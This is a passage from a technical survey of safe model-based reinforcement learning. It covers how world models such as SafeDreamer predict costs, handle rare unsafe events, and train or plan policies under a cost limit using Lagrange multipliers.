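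The reward term does not reliably make the latent state keep the information needed to predict unsafe events. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how such models fail, point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. For example, two routes to a goal might be equally long, with a hazard on one of them. A latent state that treats the routes as identical predicts the reward perfectly but does not record which route has the hazard.

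With a cost term in the training loss, omitting a hazard from the latent state raises the loss when the robot drives into it. Each latent state depends on the ones before it, so the gradient from a collision also reaches the steps that led up to it. The gradient stops at the start of the training sequence, which is 16 steps long in SafeDreamer. If the robot last saw the obstacle before that, the collision doesn't improve how the model encoded the obstacle at the time.

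### When almost every step is safe

A competent policy rarely does anything unsafe, so recordings of it contain few of the events the cost head has to predict. *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (2026) points out that safety monitors in general can therefore have high overall accuracy and still miss the critical states.

Suppose 100 (1%) of 10,000 recorded steps are unsafe. One head always predicts zero. Another correctly flags 80 of the unsafe steps but also wrongly flags 200 safe ones.

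| | Always predicts zero | Catches 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all steps it gets right) | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| Recall (share of unsafe steps it catches) | 0% | 80% |
| Precision (share of its alarms that are correct) | undefined | 29% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe steps) | 50% | 89% |

The useless head has the higher accuracy. In practice, a head trained with the loss above would not output exactly zero, because its first unsafe step would then make the loss infinite. If it cannot tell safe states from unsafe ones, its best output is 0.01 everywhere, and its average loss is

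$$-0.01 \ln 0.01 - 0.99 \ln 0.99 \approx 0.056 \text{ nats per step}.$$

This is also the largest reduction in loss that perfect hazard prediction could achieve. It is tiny compared with a reconstruction term that sums errors over thousands of pixels, so training can reduce the total loss substantially while the model learns almost nothing about hazards.

The constant head correctly predicts an average total cost of 10 over a 1,000-step episode, well below the customary limit of 25. But it predicts the same cost whatever the policy does, so training on it doesn't teach the policy to avoid unsafe events.

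Average error is therefore a weak test of a cost head. Shmueli and Shperberg compared predicted and real cost on simulated robots that incur a cost for moving too fast, and found an average difference of at most 0.004 per step. The predicted cost also rose and fell with the real cost during training, which a constant prediction could not do. But their figures are averages over whole batches, so false alarms could offset missed events. They say they still need to measure recall on rare costs, such as units lost in their StarCraft battles.

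In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a separate cost model identified only 20–30% of the hazardous states in a simulated ant maze after 30,000 steps of initial data collection. It needed about 500,000 training steps to reach a competent F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

### Giving unsafe steps more weight

The usual remedy is to multiply the loss on unsafe steps by a factor $w$. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) sets $w$ according to the damage, so a collision counts about 50 times as much as a normal sample. This may reduce accuracy on milder failures. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a world model, weights rare examples by the ratio of common to rare ones, but only in the head that detects task success. Its safety head, which predicts contact with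 obstacles over the next eight actions, uses the ordinary loss.

Weighting distorts the predicted probabilities. If a state is unsafe with true probability $p$, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

With $w = 10$, a head that cannot distinguish between states outputs 0.092 instead of 0.01, and its predicted cost per episode rises from 10 to 92. A state with a real risk of 20% gets a prediction of 71%. The overestimate is smaller when the head can clearly separate safe from unsafe states, since probabilities of 0 and 1 do not change. In ambiguous states, the policy will train as though the cost limit were tighter than it is. Dividing the predicted odds by $w$ recovers the original probabilities.

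Huang and colleagues tried different weights on unsafe steps in two SafeDreamer tasks, PointGoal1 and PointGoal2. They found that a heavier weight may help reduce cost. They attribute this to the rarity of unsafe steps and advise tuning the weight for each environment.

When Huang and colleagues removed the reconstruction loss on PointGoal1, reward rose more slowly and cost did not fall. On PointGoal2, a larger sampled state $z_t$ led to a bigger drop in cost. SafeDreamer's standard $z_t$ has 48 variables with 48 possible values each. They conclude that the cost head depends on how well the latent state captures the scene.

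That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is narrow. All the tests used one robot and one type of task at two difficulty levels, and only the test of weights covered both levels. Neither level has obstacles that move by themselves. The tests also measured the cost of the resulting policy rather than the recall of the cost head. Removing reconstruction also made reward rise more slowly, so the latent state may have become worse overall.

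### Estimating cost beyond the rollout

The cost head predicts only the current cost, and an imagined rollout typically ends after 15 steps. SafeDreamer repeats each action four times, so its rollouts cover about 60 steps of a 1,000-step episode. A policy could appear safe throughout a rollout while heading for a hazard beyond its end.

The cost critic $V_c$ estimates the total discounted cost to expect from a latent state if the agent keeps following its current policy. Its training target combines the costs predicted during the rollout with its own estimates of what comes later:

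$$C^{\lambda}_t = \hat{c}_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,V_c(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, C^{\lambda}_{t+1}\big], \qquad C^{\lambda}_H = V_c(s_H).$$

Here $s_t$ is the latent state $(h_t, z_t)$, $\hat{c}_t$ is the cost head's prediction and $H$ is the last step of the rollout. SafeDreamer sets the discount $\gamma$ to 0.997, so a cost 100 steps ahead counts for 74% of its value. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.95 puts about half the weight on the full rollout and the rest on shorter stretches that switch to the critic's estimate earlier.

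For example, suppose a robot will enter a hazard 20 imagined steps from now and stay there for 5 steps, with a cost of 1 at each. A 15-step rollout would contain no cost. An accurate critic would estimate the remaining cost at 4.9 in the rollout's final state, so the target at the first step would be about 4.7.

Reward and cost have separate critics. The weight on cost changes throughout training, and each change would make a single critic for reward minus weighted cost out of date. Shmueli and Shperberg point out that with separate critics, both estimates stay valid and only their combination changes.

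One of SafeDreamer's baselines suggests that looking only a short way ahead can miss unsafe events. It searched for good actions using the benchmark's true simulator instead of a learned model, looking 15 steps ahead without a cost critic. It still struggled to stay safe on PointButton1. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the missing critic, though the small search, with only 150 candidate action sequences, may also have contributed. In Shmueli and Shperberg's StarCraft battles, removing both the cost critic and the Lagrange multiplier (the adjustable weight on cost) led to two or three more casualties on one map and about one more on another. Because both parts were removed together, this result does not show how much each contributes.

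Future cost is hard to learn because it is zero in most states and large in a few. SafeDreamer first compresses its targets with $\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, which turns 4.7 into 1.74 and 100 into 4.6. The critic outputs probabilities for a row of fixed values from −20 to 20, and it is trained on a two-hot target, which splits its weight between the two fixed values nearest the compressed target. If the fixed values were whole numbers, a target of 1.74 would put a weight of 0.26 on 1 and 0.74 on 2. This turns regression into classification, so a rare large target does not produce a very large gradient.

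Huang and colleagues' formula for reading out the estimate handles rare costs poorly because it averages the compressed values before converting them back. Suppose the future cost from a state is 100 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise. The true average is 10, but the average compressed value is 0.46, which converts back to only 0.59. When costs are positive and vary by chance, the estimate is always too low, which makes the state look safer than it is. How often this matters in practice has to be tested. Converting the values back before averaging would avoid most of the error.

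Small overestimates matter too. Huang and colleagues note that the head and critic may estimate a slightly positive cost even in a safe state. An error of 0.002 per step adds up to 2 over an episode, so a planner with a cost limit of zero might reject every option. They set the limit at 2 for camera tasks.

### Recorded states and imagined ones

The heads train on posterior states, but during an imagined rollout their inputs are the prior's forecasts. Even if a forecast contains the right information, it may differ from any state the head was trained on. The critic trains on imagined states, so it doesn't have this mismatch, but its targets still depend on the cost head's predictions for those states.

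Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured this mismatch by applying the same head to encoded real frames and to imagined ones. The head's average error was 3% higher on imagined frames for one trained model (12.9 frames, up from 12.5) and 74% higher for another (18.0, up from 10.4). The second model was also much less accurate at predicting one step ahead. When Singh trained a head on both real and imagined frames, the difference for the second model shrank to 11%, which suggests that most of the added error came from unfamiliar inputs rather than missing information.

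That head predicted the distance to a goal in steps, not a safety cost. The experiment used a toy two-room environment and a different kind of world model, with no decoder and no pairing of posterior and prior. The KL term in a recurrent state-space model should reduce the mismatch but may not eliminate it. In a driving test by Kwon and colleagues, which is closer to the case of a cost head, an obstacle detector did worse on imagined states than on posterior ones.

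Singh's remedy would apply to costs fairly easily. A designer could start from a recorded state, run the prior forward under the recorded actions, and train the cost head to predict the recorded costs from the imagined states. The labels would be noisy wherever the environment is unpredictable, because the imagined states may not match the recorded ones. For example, an imagined obstacle may have moved left when the real one moved right.

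### Hazards the sensors do not show

Some hazards do not appear in the observations. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, trained Dreamer world models to help a robot arm lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. The arm failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials with only an ordinary camera, but never failed when an infrared camera was added.

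The camera-only features predicted overheating with 87% accuracy, but their balanced accuracy was only 63%, where chance is 50%. The choice of metric also matters in a test on 16-step rollouts. Kim and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.90 for the camera-only model, but their figures imply that "safe" was the class to detect. Recalculated for the unsafe class, the score is about 0.50, compared with 0.87 for the model with infrared. Most of the errors were false alarms. In one example, the camera-only model predicted overheating even as the robot lifted the pan. Training gives a policy little incentive to lift a pan if the model predicts the same outcome either way.

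The model can also fail to predict an event that is easy to see once it happens, if its observations lack the information needed to predict it. In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera showed a spill clearly once it happened but could not show beforehand whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake on only one sequence.

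Adding sensors to every robot may be impractical, but extra information is often available during training. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator's internal data, such as the exact positions of hazards and the robot's velocity, to train an agent that has only a camera when deployed. It learns two world models, one from images and one from the internal data. The reward and cost heads and both critics use the internal data. Another loss term pulls the camera-based latent state towards one computed from both the image and the internal data. After training, the agent keeps only the camera-based model and the policy.

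On three tasks from the Guard benchmark, the extra information raised the average reward to 10.68, from 4.52 for SafeDreamer, but training took 28% longer. Safety stayed about the same, with a slightly higher average cost of 4.59, against 4.24 for SafeDreamer. In separate tests, the gain was marginal when the heads and critics had the extra information but the camera-based state did not learn from it. This fits the idea that the deployed latent state has to encode the hazard.

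On PointButton1, PIGDreamer did no better than SafeDreamer. Even an agent with direct access to the internal data failed to improve there, so those data seem to have contained nothing useful for that task. The paper also reports final costs of 12.5 and 2.0 for PIGDreamer on PointButton1 in two separate comparisons, so small differences in its cost figures deserve little weight.

Dongchi Huang and colleagues also claim to prove that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. Their proof shows that full information can only raise a value that the agent maximises. But a safe agent tries to keep cost low, which reverses the inequality. If a hazard is equally likely to be on the left or the right, an agent that can see it always avoids it, while one that cannot hits it half the time. The lowest achievable cost is therefore higher without the information, so the theorem does not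 establish that these agents underestimate risk. The experiments support the method better than the proof does.

### Harm without a label

All of these methods rely on recordings that contain the harm to be predicted. In a minimal example from Shmueli and Shperberg, an agent chooses between a safe action with no reward and an unsafe one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If the model's data contain no example of the unsafe event, the cost head may predict zero cost for both actions. The policy then chooses the unsafe action no matter how heavily it weights cost, because the predicted cost is zero.

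More data can correct that error if the environment assigns a cost to the event. If the cost signal omits a type of harm, its cost label is zero, and further training only moves the head's prediction closer to zero. Kim and colleagues, for example, labelled a spill as a failure only when more than five grains of rice were visible outside the bottle, so a perfect classifier trained on those labels would rate a spill of four grains as safe.

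## How is a policy trained on imagined rollouts under a cost limit?

While the policy trains on imagined rollouts, a Lagrange multiplier sets how heavily predicted cost counts against predicted reward. The multiplier rises whenever predicted cost exceeds the limit.

### The training loop

SafeDreamer comes in three variants. Two of them search for a good action at every step, which takes time that a moving robot may not have. The third, BSRP-Lag (background safety-reward planning with a Lagrangian), does its imagining beforehand and only has to run the policy network when it acts. With the settings that Huang and colleagues list, its loop is:

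```
fill the replay buffer with episodes from a random policy
repeat:
    sample 64 recorded sequences of 16 steps
    update the world model on them
    encode each recorded step as a latent state
    from each of these latent states, imagine 15 steps:
        sample an action from the policy
        sample the next latent state from the prior
        predict the reward and the cost
    compute reward returns R and cost returns C, last step first
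    train the reward critic towards R and the cost critic towards C
    update the policy: higher R, more randomness, lower penalty on C
    update the Lagrange multiplier: up if C is over the limit, down if under
    run the policy for one real episode and store it
```

If every recorded step starts one rollout, a single pass produces 1,024 rollouts and about 15,000 imagined steps. A real accident can happen only during the first and last lines of the loop.

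The policy gets a small bonus for randomness (entropy), because a policy that settled on one action too early would stop producing evidence about the others. In the loss Huang and colleagues give, the critics learn only from imagined states. DreamerV3 also trains its reward critic on recorded sequences, with a weight of 0.3, to improve its estimates where rewards are hard to predict. This might also help a cost critic, since recorded costs are observed rather than predicted, but Huang and colleagues do not test it in their SafeDreamer experiments.

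The later PIGDreamer (Dongchi Huang et al., 2025) keeps the 15-step rollouts, the cost returns and the same form of penalty, but changes what the critics receive as input.

### Adding up the cost of a rollout

The policy update needs one number for the cost that follows each imagined state. It uses the λ-return $C^{\lambda}_t$, the same quantity that trains the cost critic, in which $\lambda$ is the weight on the rollout and $1-\lambda$ the weight on the critic's estimate. Each return depends on the one after it, so the calculation starts at the last state and works backwards. Take a rollout of three states with a discount $\gamma$ of 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$. The cost head predicts a cost of 0 at the first state and 1 at the second. The critic estimates a future cost of 0.5 from the second state and 0.2 from the third. Then

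$$
\begin{aligned}
C^{\lambda}_3 &= 0.2,\\
C^{\lambda}_2 &= 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 1.2,\\
C^{\lambda}_1 &= 0 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.85.
\end{aligned}
$$

The critic predicts a future cost of 0.5 from the second state, but the rollout has an immediate cost of 1 there and a further 0.2 to come, for a total of 1.2. The first return would be 0.5 with $\lambda = 0$ and 1.2 with $\lambda = 1$. The value of 0.85 is halfway between them.

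Neither extreme is reliable. An untrained critic may be badly wrong, and a single rollout depends on which latent states were sampled from the prior, with prediction errors that build up at every step. The returns also serve as training targets for the critic. The target at the second state is 1.2, so the critic's estimate there will rise from 0.5, and the returns of later rollouts that stop near that state will account for the danger.

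### Putting a price on cost

The constrained problem asks for the highest reward among policies whose expected cost is at most $d$. Gradient descent cannot handle a rule like this directly, so both LAMBDA and SafeDreamer convert it into a single objective. They subtract the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, multiplied by a Lagrange multiplier $\beta$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\beta \ge 0}\; \big[\, J_R(\pi) - \beta\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big) \,\big].$$

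The multiplier sets how heavily cost is penalized in the policy's objective. While the policy's cost exceeds the limit, the multiplier rises and the policy gains more from avoiding hazards. Once cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls and the policy can take more risks for reward. If training converges, either cost equals the limit or the multiplier is zero because the limit doesn't affect which policy is best.

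In an experiment by Shmueli and Shperberg, putting too little or too much weight on cost led to fewer wins and higher cost. They trained teams of eight units for StarCraft battles with the weight fixed in advance, where a weight of 1 counts cost and reward equally. With a weight of 0, the teams won 63% of battles at an average cost of 5.28. With a weight of 1, they won 97% at a cost of 1.75. With a weight of 5, they avoided combat, won nothing and incurred the maximum cost of 8, because the cost also counts surviving units when enemies remain.

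These are averages over three runs on one map, but they illustrate why designers prefer to let training set the penalty weight. However, on a simulated robot with a tight cost limit, the learned weight rose too slowly for the policy to meet the limit. Making the weight's update steps ten times larger fixed this but lowered the reward.

### The augmented Lagrangian

The objective above changes abruptly at the cost limit. If the limit is 25 and a policy's cost is 24.9, the minimum over $\beta$ is at $\beta = 0$, so the objective equals the reward. At a cost of 25.1, $\beta$ can grow without bound and the objective falls to minus infinity. Because of this jump, As and colleagues point out, the problem is not smooth where a policy crosses the limit. The objective therefore has no gradient at that point.

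LAMBDA smooths the edge by making it expensive for the multiplier to move far from its previous value $\beta_k$. With $\Delta = J_C(\pi) - d$ for the amount over the limit, the inner problem becomes

$$\min_{\beta \ge 0}\; \Big[\, J_R(\pi) - \beta\Delta + \frac{1}{2\mu}\,(\beta - \beta_k)^2 \,\Big],$$

where a larger $\mu$ allows larger moves. (As and colleagues print $1/\mu$ instead of $1/(2\mu)$, but their update rule follows only with the 2.) Setting the derivative to zero gives the new multiplier,

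$$\beta_{k+1} = \max(0,\; \beta_k + \mu\Delta),$$

and substituting it back leaves an ordinary objective, $J_R(\pi) - \Psi$, with the penalty

$$\Psi = \begin{cases} \beta_k \Delta + \dfrac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2 & \text{if } \beta_k + \mu\Delta \ge 0,\\[2mm] -\dfrac{\beta_k^2}{2\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the augmented Lagrangian, and SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag uses the same form.

To continue the example, suppose the predicted cost is 0.85, the limit is 0.35, the current multiplier is 0.2 and $\mu$ is 0.1. The policy is over the limit by $\Delta = 0.5$. The multiplier rises to $0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and the penalty is

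$$\Psi = 0.2 \times 0.5 + \frac{0.1}{2} \times 0.5^2 = 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125.$$

The policy update depends on the slope of the penalty, so the squared term matters even though its value is small. The derivative of $\Psi$ with respect to cost is $\beta_k + \mu\Delta = 0.25$, the same as the new multiplier. A plain Lagrangian would use the old multiplier of 0.2 for this step and apply the higher one only at the next update. The augmented form removes that delay, and its penalty gets steeper the further the policy is over the limit.

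If the next updates brought the predicted cost down to zero, $\Delta$ would be −0.35 and the multiplier would fall by 0.035 per update, reaching zero on the eighth. From then on, the second case of the formula would apply and the penalty would be constant, so the policy would train on reward alone until its cost exceeded the limit again.

The speed of these changes depends on $\mu$. In the rule printed in the SafeDreamer paper, $\mu$ is always at least 1 and grows by less than a millionth at each gradient step. An overshoot of 3 would therefore raise the multiplier by at least 3 in a single update, a much larger jump than in the worked example.

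### What the limit applies to

The cost limit refers to the total cost of a real episode, but a 15-step rollout does not contain an episode. Both systems therefore need a substitute. LAMBDA averages the cost returns over the states in a rollout and treats the average as the policy's expected cost. (It does this in several sampled versions of the model and keeps the highest figure.)

The average is a reasonable substitute. SafeDreamer repeats each action four times, so it makes 250 decisions in a 1,000-step episode. With its discount factor of 0.997, a policy with a constant expected cost of $x$ per decision has a predicted future cost of about $333x$, fairly close to the $250x$ it would incur in an episode.

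In BSRP-Lag, Huang and colleagues sum the cost returns of the imagined states instead of averaging them, because they found that this brings the final policy closer to zero cost. If each of 15 imagined states has a cost return of 0.5 and the limit is 2, the average is 0.5, which is within the limit, but the sum is 7.5, which exceeds it and raises the multiplier. A limit of 2 on the sum is equivalent to a limit of about 0.13 on the average, so the stated cost limit is much stricter during training than it appears, and it does not translate directly into a permitted cost per episode.

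Another mismatch is that SafeDreamer's formal problem statement, like any CMDP, measures expected cost from the start of an episode, but its training loop starts rollouts from replayed states collected by earlier policies. A buffer full of near-collisions from early training would make the current policy look more dangerous than it is, while one recorded almost entirely on open floor could make it look safer.

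BSRP-Lag updates its multiplier using these imagined costs. Shmueli and Shperberg's method uses the costs of real episodes instead, so a model that underestimates cost cannot keep the multiplier too low.

### Why a limit of 2 and not 0

SafeDreamer aims for a final cost close to zero, but it sets the limit to 2 for camera tasks because small errors in predicted cost could make the planner reject every option if the limit were zero.

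The multiplier has a related problem when the limit is zero. It falls only when predicted cost is below the limit, so if predictions are never negative, it can only rise or stay the same. Suppose the summed cost return never drops below 0.05, even when the robot stands still on an empty floor. With $\mu = 1$, the multiplier gains at least 0.05 at every update and is at least 50 after a thousand updates. By then, reward has almost no influence on the policy, and the remaining cost is a prediction error that no behaviour can remove.

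A limit of 2 leaves room for such prediction errors. Huang and colleagues report that, with this limit, all three variants consistently moved towards nearly zero cost in the camera tasks. BSRP-Lag also worked with a limit of zero on some tasks, though it needed more data to converge. This would make sense if the prediction errors shrink as the model improves. Huang and colleagues kept the limit at zero for tasks with low-dimensional inputs, where SafeDreamer computes the cost from reconstructed sensor readings.

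Slack in the cost limit that allows for prediction errors also allows real hazards of the same size, because the penalty is the same for both. Ideally, a designer would choose the limit after measuring the costs the model predicts in states known to be safe.

### Gradients through the model, or around it

One way to update the policy's parameters is to send gradients back through the world model. Because the model is a chain of differentiable functions, we can calculate how a small change in an action would alter later latent states and the predicted cost. LAMBDA trains its policy this way for both reward and cost. Any differentiable world model could replace its RSSM, according to As and colleagues.

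The alternative is a score-function method, which treats the model as a black box. It samples actions, records the returns, and makes an action more probable if it turned out better than the critic expected. With $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with parameters $\theta$, the gradient for reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(R^{\lambda}_t - V_r(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

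Hafner and colleagues use this estimator, called Reinforce, in DreamerV3 for both discrete and continuous actions.

For example, suppose a policy draws its steering value $a$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the model predicts a cost of $0.5 - 2a$. The correct gradient of the expected cost with respect to the mean is −2, and differentiating through the model gives this value for every sample. The score-function estimate is the cost times $a/0.1^2$, which is 3 for $a = 0.1$ and −7 for $a = -0.1$. These average to −2, but a single sample could easily have the wrong sign. Subtracting the critic's estimate of 0.5 from the cost changes both estimates to −2. Other draws would still give different values, such as 0 at $a = 0$ and −8 at $a = 0.2$, so the critic reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

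*SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid to copy recorded human movements. On walking, running and sprinting, training with gradients through the world model matched the best result of proximal policy optimization (PPO) inside the same model, with about 64 times fewer imagined steps. PPO is a score-function method that reuses each batch of experience for several small updates and limits how far the policy can move from the one that generated the batch.

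The 64-fold reduction in imagined steps saves computing time but should not be read as a gain in safety, since the task had no cost limit. The task also gave an informative reward at every step. The model was deterministic, whereas gradients through SafeDreamer's categorical latent variables would have to rely on the straight-through approximation.

Gradients through a model can be wrong even when its cost predictions are fairly accurate, because they depend on how the predicted costs change with the action. Zidan and colleagues warn that such gradients are very sensitive to errors and can lead a policy to behaviour that works only inside the model. Costs may be especially hard because a hazard's true cost jumps from 0 to 1 at its edge and is flat everywhere else. Any useful gradient therefore comes from how the cost head happens to blur the edge.

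Long rollouts also make training harder, because the gradient is a product with one factor per step. If each step amplifies a small change by a factor of 1.5, fifteen steps amplify it about 440 times. When Liao and colleagues lengthened their rollouts from 64 to 128 steps, the time needed to reach a target return nearly tripled and the final return fell.

A critic allows shorter rollouts. In the same experiments, training without a critic failed at 16 steps or fewer, while training with a critic at 16 steps did as well as training without one at 32. The critic also improved recovery from pushes in simulation, which the return did not capture. Of two policies with similar returns, the one trained with a critic regained its balance within 2.4 seconds, while the other kept stumbling after even the gentlest push and fell after the hardest. The benefits of recovering from a push, like those of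 avoiding a distant hazard, extend beyond the end of the rollout.

PPO does not need gradients from the model, so the model can have abrupt changes and discrete variables. Shmueli and Shperberg update the policy with $A^R - \beta A^C$, the reward advantage minus the cost advantage weighted by $\beta$. An advantage is how much more reward, or cost, an action led to than the critic expected. They rescale both advantages to a standard deviation of 1 so that $\beta$ means the same thing whatever the units of reward. For example, an action with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 1.5 becomes more likely when $\beta = 0.5$ (the difference is 0.25) and less likely when $\beta = 1$ (the difference is −0.5).

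A policy trained with PPO can still exploit the model. PPO limits how much the policy changes in each update, but many small updates can lead to behaviour that works only in imagination. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, note that the long rollouts PPO needs make this worse because prediction errors compound. They nevertheless trained policies with PPO on rollouts of more than a hundred steps, after training their model to predict several steps ahead from its own output.

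It is not entirely clear which approach BSRP-Lag uses. Huang and colleagues describe it as stochastic backpropagation, which means taking gradients through the model, but their printed loss holds the reward and cost returns fixed and contains no log-probability of the actions. Taken literally, this loss would train only the policy's randomness, so either the formula or the description must be a mistake. Other developers still use both approaches. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) went back to gradients through the model and describes this as a departure from DreamerV3.

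### Scoring one imagined state at random

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* describes ITES, a 2026 method that splits the agent into two policies and does not add up imagined costs. The high-level policy chooses a subgoal about ten steps away, and the low-level policy controls the joints or wheels to reach it.

The high-level policy has a cost limit and a Lagrange multiplier much like the ones above. Its training objective favors subgoals that are valuable, reachable and probably safe, and penalizes the cost expected until the end of the episode, weighted by the multiplier. This penalty turned out to be necessary. Without it, the policy could choose a subgoal that was itself safe but lay on the far side of an obstacle, and the low-level policy would have to find a way round.

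ITES trains its low-level policy on imagined rollouts. At each update, it picks a random number of steps $n$, smaller than the distance to a subgoal, and runs the world model forward that far. It then uses a separate cost model to estimate how likely the final state is to be safe, ignoring the states in between. A fixed weight, rather than a Lagrange multiplier, balances this estimate against progress towards the subgoal.

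Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, who developed ITES, first tried adding up the costs of all the imagined states, but this made training less stable and the policies less safe. They attribute this to exploding gradients, particularly over 10 to 20 steps, and to accumulating prediction errors. They also argue that the score of a random state is an unbiased estimate of the average over the rollout, so improving it improves safety throughout the rollout.

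This argument is correct, but it weakens their explanation. If the estimate is unbiased, its gradient is on average the gradient of the mean cost, which includes the latest and least reliable states. For nine imagined steps, the sum has nine times this gradient. Some of the instability may have come from a safety term that was nine times too strong, which a smaller weight would have fixed. A comparison with the average over all the states would settle this.

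In a C-shaped maze, ITES got a simulated four-legged robot to the goal in 88% of test episodes. SafeDreamer never reached the goal, because the reward was the straight-line distance to it and the route led away from it at first. The average cost of ITES was 15.2, under the limit of 25, but the reported spread over five runs was 17.3. If that is a standard deviation, at least one run must have exceeded the limit.

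The division of labour seems to matter more than the random sampling. A version without the high-level policy could look only ten steps ahead and incurred much higher costs on PointGoal1, and longer rollouts made its world model diverge. ITES uses a simpler model than an RSSM, averaging several networks that predict the next state from low-dimensional inputs. It also needs a designer to specify how states correspond to subgoals. Its results therefore do not show that summed costs are a problem for SafeDreamer, which uses very different latent states and critics.

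### Learning the balance from comparisons

A more radical approach replaces the weighted cost penalty with a learned score. *Learning Reward–Cost Balance in Safe RL via Score-Based World Models* (2026) argues that most safe methods combine reward and cost linearly, which gives little guidance when the two interact in complicated ways. Its method, USB-RL, learns to score outcomes from pairwise comparisons, without human labels. The score must rise with reward and fall with cost, but it need not be a linear combination of them. When the agent plans, it first discards imagined actions that look unsafe, then ranks the rest by score.

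The rule that more reward is better and more cost is worse settles only some comparisons. By this rule, an outcome with a reward of 10 and a cost of 2 is better than one with a reward of 8 and a cost of 5. The rule doesn't determine whether the first outcome is also better than one with a reward of 15 and a cost of 6, because two scores that both follow it can rank them differently. Reward minus 0.1 times cost gives the higher score to the riskier outcome, 14.4 to 9.8, while reward minus 10 times cost gives the higher score to the safer one, −10 to −45.

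Unlabelled experience cannot show which of the two is right, because that depends on how much harm people will accept for a given benefit. The trade-off in the learned score must come from something else, such as the structure of the network or the way the method selects pairs. In a CMDP, a person sets the trade-off explicitly by choosing the limit $d$. USB-RL keeps a similar safeguard by first removing unsafe actions, then using the learned score to choose only among the remaining ones.

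The objection to linear combinations also applies less to LAMBDA and SafeDreamer than to methods with a fixed penalty, because these two methods keep changing the multiplier until the policy meets the limit. At any one moment, their objective is still linear in reward and cost, apart from the small squared term. USB-RL achieved strong returns with far fewer safety violations than earlier methods on robot-control and driving benchmarks.

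## Can the model also check or choose actions while the agent acts?

The world model can also run while the robot is moving. Before each real action, it can predict the likely result, so the agent can avoid a collision that its policy would have caused.

The agent can also use the model while acting, by predicting ahead from the current latent state. It can search for an action with the model, which is called planning, or use the model as a shield that replaces the policy's action only when that action looks dangerous. This look-ahead affects only the next action, whereas training on imagined rollouts improves the policy's later behaviour. Looking ahead is most useful during data collection, when a partly trained policy is acting in the real environment.

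### Searching for an action at every step

Two variants of SafeDreamer plan. The simpler one is OSRP, short for online safety-reward planning. At each decision, it works as follows:

1. Encode the latest observation to get the current latent state.
2. Draw 500 sequences of 15 actions from a normal distribution, which has its own mean and spread for each step.
3. Run every sequence through the world model and predict its rewards and costs.
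4. Keep the sequences whose predicted cost is within the limit.
5. Rank these by predicted reward, take the best few, and refit the mean and spread to them.
6. Do steps 2 to 5 six times in all, then draw a sequence from the final distribution and execute only its first action.

The agent discards the rest of the sequence and plans again at the next decision. Each decision takes 45,000 imagined steps. For tasks with low-dimensional inputs, Huang and colleagues add a few sequences from a policy trained only on reward, which speeds up the search.

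The cost limit applies to a whole episode, so the planner scales up the cost of the short rollout. With $L$ for the episode length and $H$ for the number of imagined steps, a sequence passes if

$$\frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,\hat{c}_t < d.$$

If $L$ is 1,000, $H$ is 15 and the limit $d$ is 2, the predicted costs of a sequence must total less than 0.03, so a single step that the cost head confidently labels unsafe rules out the sequence.

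When too few sequences pass, the planner ignores reward, ranks all the sequences by predicted cost, and refits to those with the lowest cost. This moves the next round towards safer actions, and if enough sequences pass then, the planner considers reward again. It always returns an action, even when every option looks unsafe.

The planner does not check the sequence it finally draws. Suppose half of the best sequences steer left around a pillar and the other half steer right. Their average goes straight into the pillar. Later rounds can reject such sequences and settle on one side, but no round follows the last refit.

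The filter in step 4 also ignores everything after the 15th imagined step. Huang and colleagues left the cost critic out of the filter to avoid the critic's errors. The second variant, OSRP-Lag, uses the critic to rank the safe sequences, scoring each by predicted reward minus a multiplier times predicted long-term cost. The multiplier depends on how far the cost of real episodes exceeds the limit, now and in the past, and on any recent rise in that cost. It cannot exceed 0.1. With the published settings, a single episode whose cost exceeds the limit by 1 raises the multiplier to this maximum, so it works almost like an on/off switch.

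### Moving obstacles and precise pushing

Planning earned more reward than SafeDreamer's trained policy, BSRP-Lag, on PointButton1, where gremlins move around the floor. Huang and colleagues suggest that the planner benefits from predicting the gremlins' movements in real time.

The trained policy did best on PointPush1, where the best strategy is for the robot to wedge its head into a gap in the box and push quickly. BSRP-Lag learned to do this, but both planners had difficulty finding it. A random search over 15 actions is unlikely to find a manoeuvre that needs many precise movements in a row, whereas a policy can learn it over thousands of updates. On PointGoal2, which has more obstacles, OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP.

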